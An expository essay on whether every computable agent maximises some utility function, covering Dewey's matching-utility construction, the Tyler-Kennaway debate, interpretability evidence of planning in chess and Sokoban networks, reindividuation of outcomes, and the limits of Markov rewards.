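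Ties cause similar trouble in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which proves that a utility function exists but in general doesn't provide a way to find it. Lopez-Wild proved a version that does, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*. This version keeps the usual consistency conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. It also requires a program that, given any simple gamble (one with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities), lists everything the agent likes strictly better and everything it likes strictly less. A program can then compute a utility function from the preferences.

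Under these conditions, a program can always eventually confirm that an agent prefers one simple gamble to another, but it may never be able to confirm that the agent is indifferent between them. Lopez-Wild also proved a partial converse, that a computable utility function yields preferences of the required kind if the set of outcomes is computably compact. It is an open question whether the theorem needs that restriction.

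Lopez-Wild's theorem assumes that the agent ranks gambles consistently, which is much more than Dewey's proof assumes. Dewey's proof starts from an agent function, which specifies what the agent does after each history and needn't come from any such ranking. The stronger assumption gives a stronger result, because the ranking determines the utility function completely, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Dewey's construction provides one of many utility functions that would produce the same behaviour.

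### The cost of the search

With two actions, two observations and ten steps, a naive search scores all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete histories to choose the first action. Even if it stops checking each history at the first mismatch, it makes 2,095,104 calls to $A$ to find the action that a single call would have given.

The search scores fewer histories at each later step because fewer remain, but it still scores almost 1.4 million over the whole run to reproduce ten actions. For a run of a hundred steps, it would have to score about 10⁶⁰ histories for the first action alone.

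Dewey's result is about agent functions and doesn't guarantee that a practical program exists. If $A$ needs most of the available time to choose its move, a program that searches through histories on the same machine will answer too late, so its agent function on that machine will differ from $A$'s.

### Rewarding a set of acceptable histories

Leike and colleagues used the same idea to support reward modelling, a way of training AI systems in which one model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants and then supplies the rewards for training an agent. They needed some reason to think that a suitable reward function exists at all.

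The existence proof starts with $H$, the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. Every few steps, the agent receives a reward if its history so far belongs to $H$, and nothing otherwise. According to the proof, an optimal agent will then stay in $H$ with probability 1. If $H$ contains only the histories that some agent $A$ could produce, this is close to the matching utility split into periodic rewards. Usually $H$ would be larger, because a user will accept many ways of doing a job.

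The proof assumes only that $H$ isn't empty, which is slightly too weak. It needs at least one policy that keeps the history in $H$ whatever the environment does. If $H$ contains only a single history, in which a coin lands heads, and the coin can also land tails, no policy can guarantee this. The matching utility always meets the condition, because the agent can always take the action that $A$ would take next.

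Leike and colleagues list four things that could go wrong in practice. The reward model may be too small to represent the right function, may need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it, or may generalise badly to new situations. Even with the right rewards, the trained agent's behaviour may not end up close enough to $H$. Agents can fail to find the best policy, for example because they explore too little or because rewards are too sparse.

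The original matching utility would be a very sparse reward. An untrained agent that chooses at random between two actions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching $A$ ten times in a row. The chance of matching it a hundred times in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰, so the agent would almost always score 0 and have nothing to learn from. Scoring each action separately would give it useful feedback from the start.

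Reward modelling also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing the right behaviour. A user may be able to recognise a good research paper without being able to write one. The matching utility lacks this advantage, because the only way to judge an action is to work out what $A$ would have done.

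## The objection that the utility function does no work

Many readers feel that Dewey's proof is a trick even where it is valid, because the matching utility function seems to play no part in producing the behaviour. Richard Kennaway made this objection to Tim Tyler in a long comment exchange on the forum LessWrong, and neither persuaded the other.

### Tyler and Kennaway

The argument began in the comments on *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* (2011), a post by multifoliaterose about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should decide which causes people support. One commenter suggested that her utility function was probably bounded and that everyday matters such as her health made up most of it. Another asked everybody to stop attributing utility functions to people, even as an abstraction, because people are inconsistent and often confused about what they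 want.

Tyler, who had circulated Dewey's paper in April 2011, replied that people do have utility functions and quoted the proof. He thought that any computable agent has one.

Kennaway answered that this was true only in a trivial sense. He called Dewey's function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. He said that the agent doesn't use the function to make its choices and that an observer can't use it to predict them.

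Tyler said this missed the purpose of the construction, which is to build a utility maximiser that does whatever the original agent would do in the same environment. Kennaway thought the construction failed even at that. As he described it, the maximiser runs an internal copy of the agent to see what the agent would do, labels that action with utility 1, and then does it, so the labelling has no influence on what happens.

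Tyler didn't see why it should matter that the maximiser contains a copy of the agent. He argued that a utility maximiser assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest utility, and this machine does that. If it didn't assign utilities, it wouldn't be a utility maximiser, and there would be no proof that a utility maximiser can imitate any computable agent. Kennaway replied that the machine chooses its action before it assigns any utilities.

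### Can anyone compute the function in advance?

Kennaway also said that even the agent could calculate the function only in hindsight. That would be a good objection to a cruder construction, which gives utility 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to all others.

The record of a single run doesn't contain enough information to reproduce an agent that outputs 0 and then copies its observation. Suppose someone watches the agent output 0, observe 1, output 1 and observe 0, and then gives utility 1 to the history 0110 and 0 to every other history. A maximiser of this function will output 0 first, and if it then observes 1, it will output 1. But if it observes 0, it can no longer produce the recorded history, so both actions are worth 0 and it might not copy the observation.

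Dewey's function comes from $A$, which specifies what the agent would do after any observations, including ones that never arrive. Anyone who has $A$ can therefore work out the utility of every history before the agent acts. The objection that the function is constructed in hindsight is wrong, though it is true that nobody can write the function down without already knowing how the agent behaves.

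### Four programs with the same behaviour

Whether the utilities do any work depends on which program we have in mind. At least four different programs share the agent function $A$.

| Program | How it selects an action | Effect of reversing the sign of the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | Runs $A$ | It has no utilities to reverse |
| Labeller | Runs $A$, labels the result 1, then does it | None |
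| Wrapper | Runs $A$, gives that action 1 and all others 0, then takes the action with the highest number | Takes a different action |
| Full search | Computes the expected per-step matching utility of every action, then takes the highest | Takes a different action |

Kennaway described the labeller. Its last instruction never reads the label, so a programmer could delete the label and nothing would change.

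In a related exchange, Tyler gave a slightly different recipe for the wrapper. This wrapper lists all the possible actions and compares their numbers. Tampering with the numbers would change what it does, so they have some influence, but they only encode a decision that the program has already made. Suppose a manager decides whom to hire and writes the name on a form, and a clerk sends the offer to that person. Forging the form would change who gets the job, but the form doesn't explain why the manager picked that person.

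The full search follows the formula literally. It scores the possible histories, averages the scores and compares the averages before choosing an action, so Kennaway's claim that the maximiser doesn't pick its action by utility is false of this program. But it computes each score by running $A$ to check whether the actions match. Replacing the search with a single call to $A$ would make the program faster and leave only the original agent.

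Tyler is right, then, about behaviour. Another defender of the proof made the point well: if someone claims that human behaviour doesn't fit any utility function, one counterexample refutes the claim, however trivial it is. (This assumes that people are deterministic, or that their random bits count as observations.)

Kennaway is right about the process that produces the behaviour, because the proof shows only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising utility. An engineer could build a computer that compares expected utilities and switches the heating on at the same temperatures as a thermostat, but this wouldn't mean that the thermostat compares expected utilities.

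### Does a universal modelling tool explain anything?

Tyler also defended utility functions as a general tool for modelling agents. He compared them with universal computers, which are useful to scientists even though they can simulate anything. He argued that it doesn't matter if an agent works differently inside from the model, just as it doesn't matter that a computer model of a bridge is made of bits and the bridge isn't.

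Several critics thought this universality was the problem. One compared utility functions to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, which could reproduce the motions of the planets if astronomers added enough of them. Another said that if every possible action can be justified by some utility function, then no action is irrational and decision theory is about as useful as theology. Kennaway likened Dewey's function to a theory of physics that assigns "true" to whatever happens and "false" to whatever doesn't.

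Tyler's analogy answers part of this. A framework isn't defective just because it can express useless models, any more than a programming language is defective because people can write bad programs in it. However, a scientist who simulates a bridge learns something from the particular program she runs, because it contains the weight of the deck and the strength of the cables. She learns nothing about the bridge from the fact that a universal computer could run some program that matches it. The same is true of utility functions, so we should ask what the particular utility function that matches an agent can do.

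Tyler named several benefits of a utility function. It separates the fixed part of an agent from its beliefs, which change with the evidence. It shows which outcomes the agent is trying to bring about. It also lets us compare very different agents, such as a person and a machine, and combine their interests using the standard methods of economics.

Separating utilities from beliefs can explain why people who want the same things act differently. In the umbrella example, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 30% takes the umbrella and one who puts it at 20% leaves it at home.

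We can also describe the same two walkers with matching utilities. The first gets 1 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, and the second gets the reverse, so they now appear to want opposite things. If we lower the first walker's estimate to 20% and keep his utilities the same, he still takes the umbrella, because under this description his action depends only on his utility function, not on his beliefs.

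It also loses the reason for reading the forecast. With the original utilities, the forecast was valuable because the walker could act on it. Under the matching utility, reading the forecast is worth 1 and deciding without it is worth 0, only because the original walker reads it. The values would be the same if the forecast were pure noise.

Another of Kennaway's objections concerned gambles. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the value of a lottery ticket depends on the value of the prizes. Suppose an agent buys a ticket every week. Its matching utility is 1 whether it wins or loses, as long as it keeps buying tickets. Most people would explain the purchases by saying that the agent wants the prize, but this utility function doesn't depend on the prize.

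Matching utilities also can't be used to combine people's interests. Suppose the two walkers have to share a decision about one umbrella, and we add up their matching utilities. Taking it and leaving it each score 1, however much either walker would mind getting wet. Ordinary utilities contain information about how much is at stake for each person, although someone still has to decide how to put them on a common scale.

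None of this counts against utility functions in general. As one commenter noted, infinitely many of them reproduce any given behaviour, and some are simpler and more useful than others. The walker's original utilities provide the benefits that Tyler listed. But Dewey's proof guarantees only that the matching utility exists, and the matching utility doesn't provide those benefits.

### Realist and constructivist utility

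The mentalistic and behaviouristic interpretations of decision theory divide along similar lines. Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* calls them realist and constructivist. Realists take utilities to be real psychological quantities, while constructivists take them to be just a summary of preferences. Early utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill were realists who thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain. But if rationality meant maximising one's own pleasure, true altruism could never be rational. Modern realists therefore usually take utility to measure the strength of a person's desires, which may include a desire for someone else's happiness.

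Kennaway argues like a realist, since he wants the utility function to be something in the agent that guides its choices. Tyler sounds more like a constructivist, but he claims more than most constructivists would. As Thoma explains, a constructivist can speak of a person's utilities only if that person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions. Tyler attributes a utility function to every computable agent, consistent or not.

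A version of Kennaway's complaint also applies to constructivism. If a person's preferences are consistent and her utilities only summarise them, then advising her to maximise her expected utility is advising her to do what she already prefers. Constructivists usually respond by advising people instead to have preferences that satisfy the consistency conditions. A person can fail to follow this advice, for example by having circular preferences. Dewey's construction leaves no advice that an agent could fail to follow, because every agent function maximises its own matching utility.

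For a realist, people can fail by their own standards. Suppose the walker has the utilities in the umbrella table, expects rain with probability 30%, and absent-mindedly leaves the umbrella behind. He has chosen an option with an expected utility of 7.0 over one with 7.4, which is a mistake even if nobody notices. If we instead construct a utility function to match what he did, leaving the umbrella becomes the best choice. A utility function that makes every mistake optimal can't describe what the walker was trying to achieve.

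The dispute also affects what we can infer from behaviour. Thoma lists three assumptions that we need in order to read a person's beliefs and desires off her choices:

- Her choices mostly reflect her preferences.
- Her preferences mostly satisfy the consistency conditions.
- The probabilities and utilities that the theorem provides correspond to her actual beliefs and desires.

Kennaway would reject the last assumption for Dewey's agents. It is controversial even for the standard theorems, because other representations may fit the same preferences, and the theorems don't show why the one with expected utilities should be psychologically accurate. Realists therefore look for independent arguments. One is that a person's utility covers everything she cares about, so when she is uncertain, her best estimate of the utility she will get should guide her. This argument can't support the matching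 utility, which omits anything the agent might care about except acting as it does.

*puzzles for some* describes someone who accepts one gamble and then refuses a strictly better version of it. The essay grants that, for any action, we could construct some combination of probabilities and utilities that recovers it, but nobody has to interpret the action that way. The person endorses a rule that he thinks strikes a good balance between risk and reward, and he doesn't think of each choice as expressing an attitude to its expected payoff.

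A constructivist can still say that utilities explain behaviour. According to Thoma, constructivists often argue that a single utility function and a single set of probabilities give a simpler and more unified account of many preferences. The philosopher David Velleman goes further, arguing that maximising expected utility makes people more intelligible to themselves and others, which gives them a reason to do it. The matching utility has to include the agent's response to every possible history, so it leaves the agent's choices no more unified than before. A constructivist can therefore agree with Kennaway that Dewey's function explains nothing, without accepting that utilities must be real quantities in the mind.

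### What would satisfy Kennaway?

In another exchange, Tyler said that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, behaves as though it values clean rooms. Kennaway owned one. Its sensor detected unusually dirty patches, and it worked on each one until the dirt was gone. But it couldn't tell whether the room was clean, and it kept going until its battery ran out or he switched it off. He concluded that the machine's purpose was to remove heavy dirt, while the purpose of having a clean room was his. A model that kept track of where it had been, and stopped once it had covered the whole floor without picking up dust, would have had that purpose itself.

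He would treat the robot as a utility maximiser only if Tyler stated the utility function and showed how the robot's physical construction causes it to take the actions that maximise that function.

A conventional chess program meets both conditions. Suppose it looks a few moves ahead and adds up the pieces, counting 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn. One line of play gives up a bishop to win a rook, a gain of 2. Another wins a pawn, a gain of 1, so the program chooses the first. If a programmer changes the value of a bishop to 5, the first line gains nothing and the program wins the pawn instead.

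Changing the numbers in Tyler's wrapper would also change its action, so that test alone is too weak. The chess program differs from the wrapper in two ways. It can score a line of play before it chooses a move, whereas the wrapper has to run $A$ first. And raising the value of a bishop makes the program less willing to give up bishops in thousands of positions, while changing one label in the wrapper affects only one action.

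*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition that comes close to meeting Kennaway's demand. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. Designers optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap is not itself an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

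Under this definition, a simple thermostat isn't an optimiser, but a program that runs the full search with the matching utility is, because the definition allows any objective. As Dewey's proof suggests, we can write a new program that implements any agent function as an optimiser. Redescribing an existing agent doesn't make it an optimiser, though, and to find out whether it is one, we have to examine how it works internally.

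That is easy for a handwritten chess program but much harder for a neural network, which runs on millions of numbers set by training. Researchers have begun to look for planning inside such networks. Board games and puzzles are convenient places to start because it is clear what planning ahead would involve.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network used by Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. In normal play, a separate search program explores possible continuations and uses the network's estimates of how good each position is. The researchers left out the search and examined whether the network, when it suggests a move in a single pass, relies only on patterns in the current position or also computes likely later moves.

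They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play: a move, the opponent's reply, and a further move. They then altered each position slightly so that a different move was best. While the network ran on the original position, they replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered position, and measured how much this reduced its preference for the correct move in the original.

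Interfering with the square where the *further* move would land did unusual damage to the network's choice of its *first* move. That square should have had no special importance if the network looked only at the present position. Parts of the network also pass information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a probe, which is a simple program trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity, identified the further move with 92% accuracy.

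The probe result alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The interference experiments are more convincing because they show that information about a later move affects the present one. That makes it very hard to argue that the network only recognises patterns in the current position.

The experiments don't show that the network has a utility function in Kennaway's sense. They follow one line of play and don't establish that the network compares several lines and picks the one with the best score. A player might see a familiar sacrifice and the checkmate that follows it without weighing alternatives. To establish that the network chooses moves by score, researchers would have to locate an internal score for the resulting positions, change it, and show that the network then prefers moves leading to whatever now scores best. The separate search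 in Leela's complete program does use such scores, but people wrote that search, so it doesn't tell us whether the network learned to do the same.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes until each one is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error from rewards. Its designers gave it no planning program and no model of the game's rules.

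The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions map the agent's intended route and where the boxes will go. The maps often appeared well before the agent made the moves, and they improved as the network did more computation.

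To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to discourage the short route and encourage the long one. This often made the agent take the long route. The plans also emerged during training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving. The agent formed them through a process resembling a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

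This is stronger evidence of planning than the chess experiments provide, because the researchers could change a plan and see the agent follow the new one. But the edit doesn't show how the agent chose its original plan. If someone changes the route in a driver's satnav, the driver will go a different way, but we still won't know whether the satnav was minimising time, distance or fuel. The training rewards don't show how the agent chooses plans either. They are a utility function in the designer's sense, but a network can learn to earn high rewards without containing a copy of that function.

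*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a similar Sokoban network, came closer to finding an evaluation. It traced how the network extends paths across the board and chooses between them. The strength of the network's internal activity along a path acts much like an estimate of the path's value, determining when the network abandons a path and which of several competing paths survives.

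This network contains numbers that help select its actions, and unlike the labels in Tyler's wrapper, they exist before it settles on a route. But they don't form a single utility function, because the network handles each box separately and each layer has its own plans and values. The numbers also rank routes on the board, and a network could rank routes well using rules of thumb about walls and corners, without deriving those rankings from a score for the finished puzzle.

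## Restricting what the utility function may depend on

Dewey's construction needs a utility function that takes all of the agent's actions as input. If utility may depend only on outcomes, we can't use that function, and some behaviour is no longer optimal under any allowed function. How much behaviour this rules out depends on which inputs the function may have.

### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent can be in one of three states, A, B and C. At each step it can stay where it is for free, or pay a penny to move from A to B, from B to C, or from C back to A. The agent always pays to move. If it starts in A with ten pennies, after three steps it is back in A with seven.

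Suppose the utility function $u$ depends only on the final state and the money left, and that more money is better in any given state. If the agent had stayed put for all three steps, it would have ended in A with ten pennies, which has a higher utility than A with seven. So the agent doesn't maximise any such $u$. The same is true of any longer run, because the agent could stay put for the last three steps and end in the same state with three more pennies. A run of one or two steps could still maximise some such $u$, since the agent may like C enough to pay two pennies for it.

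Short-sightedness doesn't explain the behaviour either. If the agent treats every step as its last, its three payments imply

$$u(A,7)\;\ge\;u(C,8)\;\ge\;u(B,9)\;\ge\;u(A,10)$$

which contradicts the assumption that more money is better. False beliefs could explain it, because an agent that wrongly expects each move to win it a pound has a good reason to pay.

The assumption about money matters as much as the restriction to final outcomes. If $u$ were minus the amount of money left, paying every time would be the best plan.

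A utility function over histories can make circling optimal even if it counts spending money as a loss. For example, if it adds two points for each move and subtracts one for each penny spent, a move that costs a penny gains a point overall, so the agent should always pay. This preference isn't necessarily strange, since people pay to ride a carousel that takes them back to where they started.

Philosophers call an agent that loses money in this way a money pump, and many use the idea to argue that preferences should be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers B to A and C to B should prefer C to A. In the version in *Decision Theory*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (Steele and Stefánsson, 2025), someone swaps A for B and B for C, then pays to swap C for A, so she ends up with A again but less money. The argument assumes that having A again is the same outcome as having had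 it all along, which is true of most goods but not of a carousel ride.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. If an agent has consistent preferences and cares only about where a path starts and ends, we can give each state a number so that the utility of a path is the number at its end minus the number at its start. For example, if states A, B and C have the numbers 0, 2 and 5, then moving from A to B is worth 2, from B to C is worth 3, and from C back to A is worth −5, so the round trip is worth 0. An agent that also pays three pennies for the round trip ends up worse off than if it had stayed at A.

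### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The preferences have to meet four conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
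- Transitivity: if it likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, it likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
- Independence: suppose two equally weighted coins both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. An agent that prefers apples to bananas prefers the coin with the apple, however the coins are weighted.
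- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function that works has the form $au + b$ with $a$ positive, so $u$ is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

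Steele and Stefánsson show how to find the numbers. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, and ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If she answers 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. (On a scale from 1 to 5 it would be 4.) We can now predict choices she has never made. She will give up Bangkok for a 90% chance of Cardiff, but not for a 60% chance.

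If we had only seen her choose Cardiff from the three cities, Bangkok could have any utility up to Cardiff's. The theorem gives an exact answer because we supplied much more information, including her preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer her.

An agent function is more like the single trip to Cardiff. Take the agent that outputs 0 and then copies its observation, and suppose that its actions don't affect what it observes. If we add 100 to the matching utility of every history that ends with the observation 1, or subtract 100 instead, the agent behaves as before, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it would rather observe 1 or 0.

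Preferences between lotteries over histories would answer that question and determine $U$ completely, but they are hard to obtain. Even with two actions, two observations and ten steps, we would need a break-even probability for each of more than a million histories. We also couldn't offer the agent many of these lotteries as real choices. For example, we can't offer it a coin toss between a history in which it pays three pennies and one in which it pays nothing, because the agent itself decides whether to pay.

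The theorem also does not exclude Dewey's construction. For any agent function $A$, we can rank lotteries over histories by the probability that the history matches $A$. This ranking meets all four conditions because it orders lotteries by expected utility, with the matching utility as $u$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the theorem applies directly to whole paths through an environment, but treats each path as unrelated to the others. The four conditions constrain behaviour only once we count some different histories as the same outcome.

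### How finely may we describe the options?

Philosophers met the same problem in ordinary choices. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, though they seem reasonable.

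We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. Maurice then has an ordinary ranking: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and finally home with cowardice.

Redescribing outcomes in this way can make anyone's preferences consistent. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, we can always split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. He picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he has odd feelings about particular pairs. Splitting Fiat in the same way makes his preferences consistent too. The agent that pays to cycle through the options can likewise treat "A, after paying to leave C" as a new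 outcome. Without limits on such descriptions, no behaviour can reveal intransitive preferences, so the transitivity requirement doesn't constrain behaviour.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used this problem against the moderate Humean view that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. He argued that this view, inspired by David Hume, collapses into the extreme Humean view that no preferences are irrational, even in combination, because a finer description can make any combination of choices consistent.

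Broome's solution in *Weighing Goods* (1991) is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split "home" in two, provided staying there really would be cowardly, because cowardice is worth caring about. Herb may not split "Fiat" in two just because the alternative has changed, so his preferences really are intransitive.

This gives transitivity some content, but we need to know what it is rational to care about, and the consistency conditions can't tell us. Filipović presses the point with a variation in which Maurice chooses mountaineering over home because he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's feelings aren't. If not, Maurice may reasonably ask why he should ignore something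 that matters to him. Either way, we have to settle much of the question of whether his preferences are rational before we can describe his options.

Broome's principle would exclude most matching utilities. It can be rational to care about a carousel ride, but it is hard to see why anyone should care whether their seventh action agrees with an entry in a table. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about what is worth wanting, which someone who only observes an agent has no neutral way to make.

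James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean without any such judgements. In *Rational preference* (1996), he complains that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed meaning for "utility" and "preference". His answer to Broome relies on preferences between outcomes that nobody could choose between. Once we split "home", Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity then requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly if mountaineering is available, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even under the finer description.

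Mamou (2018) gives a counterexample in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Because she prefers the mountains to home under any description, she fails the test that Maurice passes, yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

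Dreier could reply that we should split Rome instead, into a trip with homesickness and a trip without it. Mauricette then passes, as long as she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates a reply like this and objects that an agent would then have to check every such imaginary comparison before she could call herself rational.

Filipović's objection, that Herb can pass Dreier's test too, is harder to answer. Herb only needs to imagine choosing between "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and Volkswagen, and prefer the first. Given his feelings, he probably does. His circular choices then count as rational, and so could anyone else's. The test has another drawback for our purposes. It concerns choices that can't happen, so an observer could watch an agent forever without seeing it fail the test.

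Mamou thinks that decision theory assumes a description containing everything that matters to the agent, and that a separate theory should specify which descriptions are acceptable. But the pairings matter to Herb, so without that separate theory his choices still count as consistent. Filipović suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains. We did something similar when we stipulated that only the circling agent's final state and money counted.

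### Rewards that depend only on the present

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, usually adopt a restriction looser than letting utility depend only on the final outcome but tighter than allowing any function of the whole history. They use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and the action the agent takes there. The agent maximises the expected sum of these rewards, often giving later ones less weight.

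For a single agent, this restriction achieves very little. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, the penalty version of the matching utility is a Markov reward that makes the policy optimal. To exclude the agent that circles through A, B and C, we also have to stop the reward from depending on actions.

| What utility may depend on | Can paying to go round in circles be optimal? |
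|---|---|
| Final state and money, with more money better | Not in a run of three or more steps |
| A sum of rewards for the states visited, minus the pennies spent | Not in a long run, because staying in the best state is better |
| A sum of rewards for states and actions | Yes, if each move earns a reward |
| The whole history | Yes |

Markov rewards can't express every goal that allows more than one policy. Suppose a designer would accept any policy in a certain set and wants rewards that make those policies better than all others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets no Markov reward can do this.

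Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose a robot should give a patient one pill a day, at either its morning or its evening visit. Let the rewards for giving a pill be $a$ in the morning and $b$ in the evening, and the rewards for not giving one be $c$ in the morning and $d$ in the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable? |
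|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | No pill | $a + d$ | Yes |
| No pill | Pill | $c + b$ | Yes |
| Pill | Pill | $a + b$ | No |
| No pill | No pill | $c + d$ | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to $a+b+c+d$, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable policies' totals would then add up to more. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales the evening rewards, and Abel and colleagues prove that changing how one state leads to another doesn't help either.

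Either acceptable policy is easy to reward by itself. With $a = d = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, giving the pill only in the morning is the single best policy. Rewarding both policies together is difficult because the evening reward can't depend on what happened in the morning.

A slightly different task is partly expressible. Suppose the patient needs at least one pill and two are harmless. If each pill earns 1, the three acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1, all higher than the 0 for giving no pills. But we can't give the three acceptable policies the same score, because that would require $a = c$ and $b = d$, and then giving no pills would get that score too.

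A set of acceptable policies is a simple ordering that ranks those policies above the rest, so some orderings of policies are inexpressible too. Some orderings of complete runs are also inexpressible, as the same robot example shows. Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen sets in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible. Inexpressible sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

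They also found a less interesting kind of failure. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other. The matching utility leaves similar ties after a mistake.

### When does a goal reduce to a reward?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly when this is true. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, rather than a set of policies.

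They object to defining goals by policies because an agent pursuing such a goal has nothing to work out. Its only task is carrying out the policy or, at most, "re-expressing the policy in a different form". Kennaway made much the same complaint about Dewey's maximiser.

For any goal that meets the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, a suitable reward exists, provided it may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the change in utility. If giving one pill has a utility of 1 and giving none or two has a utility of 0, then the reward for giving a pill in the evening is 1 if the robot gave none in the morning and −1 if it gave one.

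For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Let $t$ be one step of experience, and let $F$ and $G$ be two possible futures after it. In terms of utilities, the condition is

$$u(t\text{ then }F) - u(t\text{ then }G) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(F) - u(G)\,]$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on $t$ but not on the futures. What has just happened can make the difference between two futures matter less, but it can't reverse the agent's preference between them. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward $r$ satisfies

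$$u(t\text{ then }h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and later history $h$, with expected $u$ representing the agent's preferences.

The robot's task violates the fifth condition. An evening pill is better than none if there was no morning pill, and worse if there was. The difference in value between the two evenings therefore has to change sign, but multiplying it by a number that is never negative can't reverse its sign. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a slightly weaker condition, that the past never changes which of two futures is better. This allows the multiplier to be larger than 1, but the task violates it too.

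Bowling and colleagues also discuss a risk-averse agent. A coin toss gives it 0 or 1, and it then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus three times the variance. If it always adds 1, the total is 1 or 2, and the score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it adds 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, the total is always 1, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. The best action therefore depends on the coin toss, and a Markov reward can't produce that dependence unless the state records the result.

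Recording the result reproduces the agent's behaviour but not its preferences. If the agent got 1 from the coin, our reward must favour stopping at 1 over going on to 2. Yet the agent would rather have 2 for certain than 1 for certain. It dislikes the spread of totals across the possible coin tosses, which no single history contains. Its preferences violate independence, and we might doubt whether they are reasonable, since it would choose a certain 1 over a coin toss between 1 and 2.

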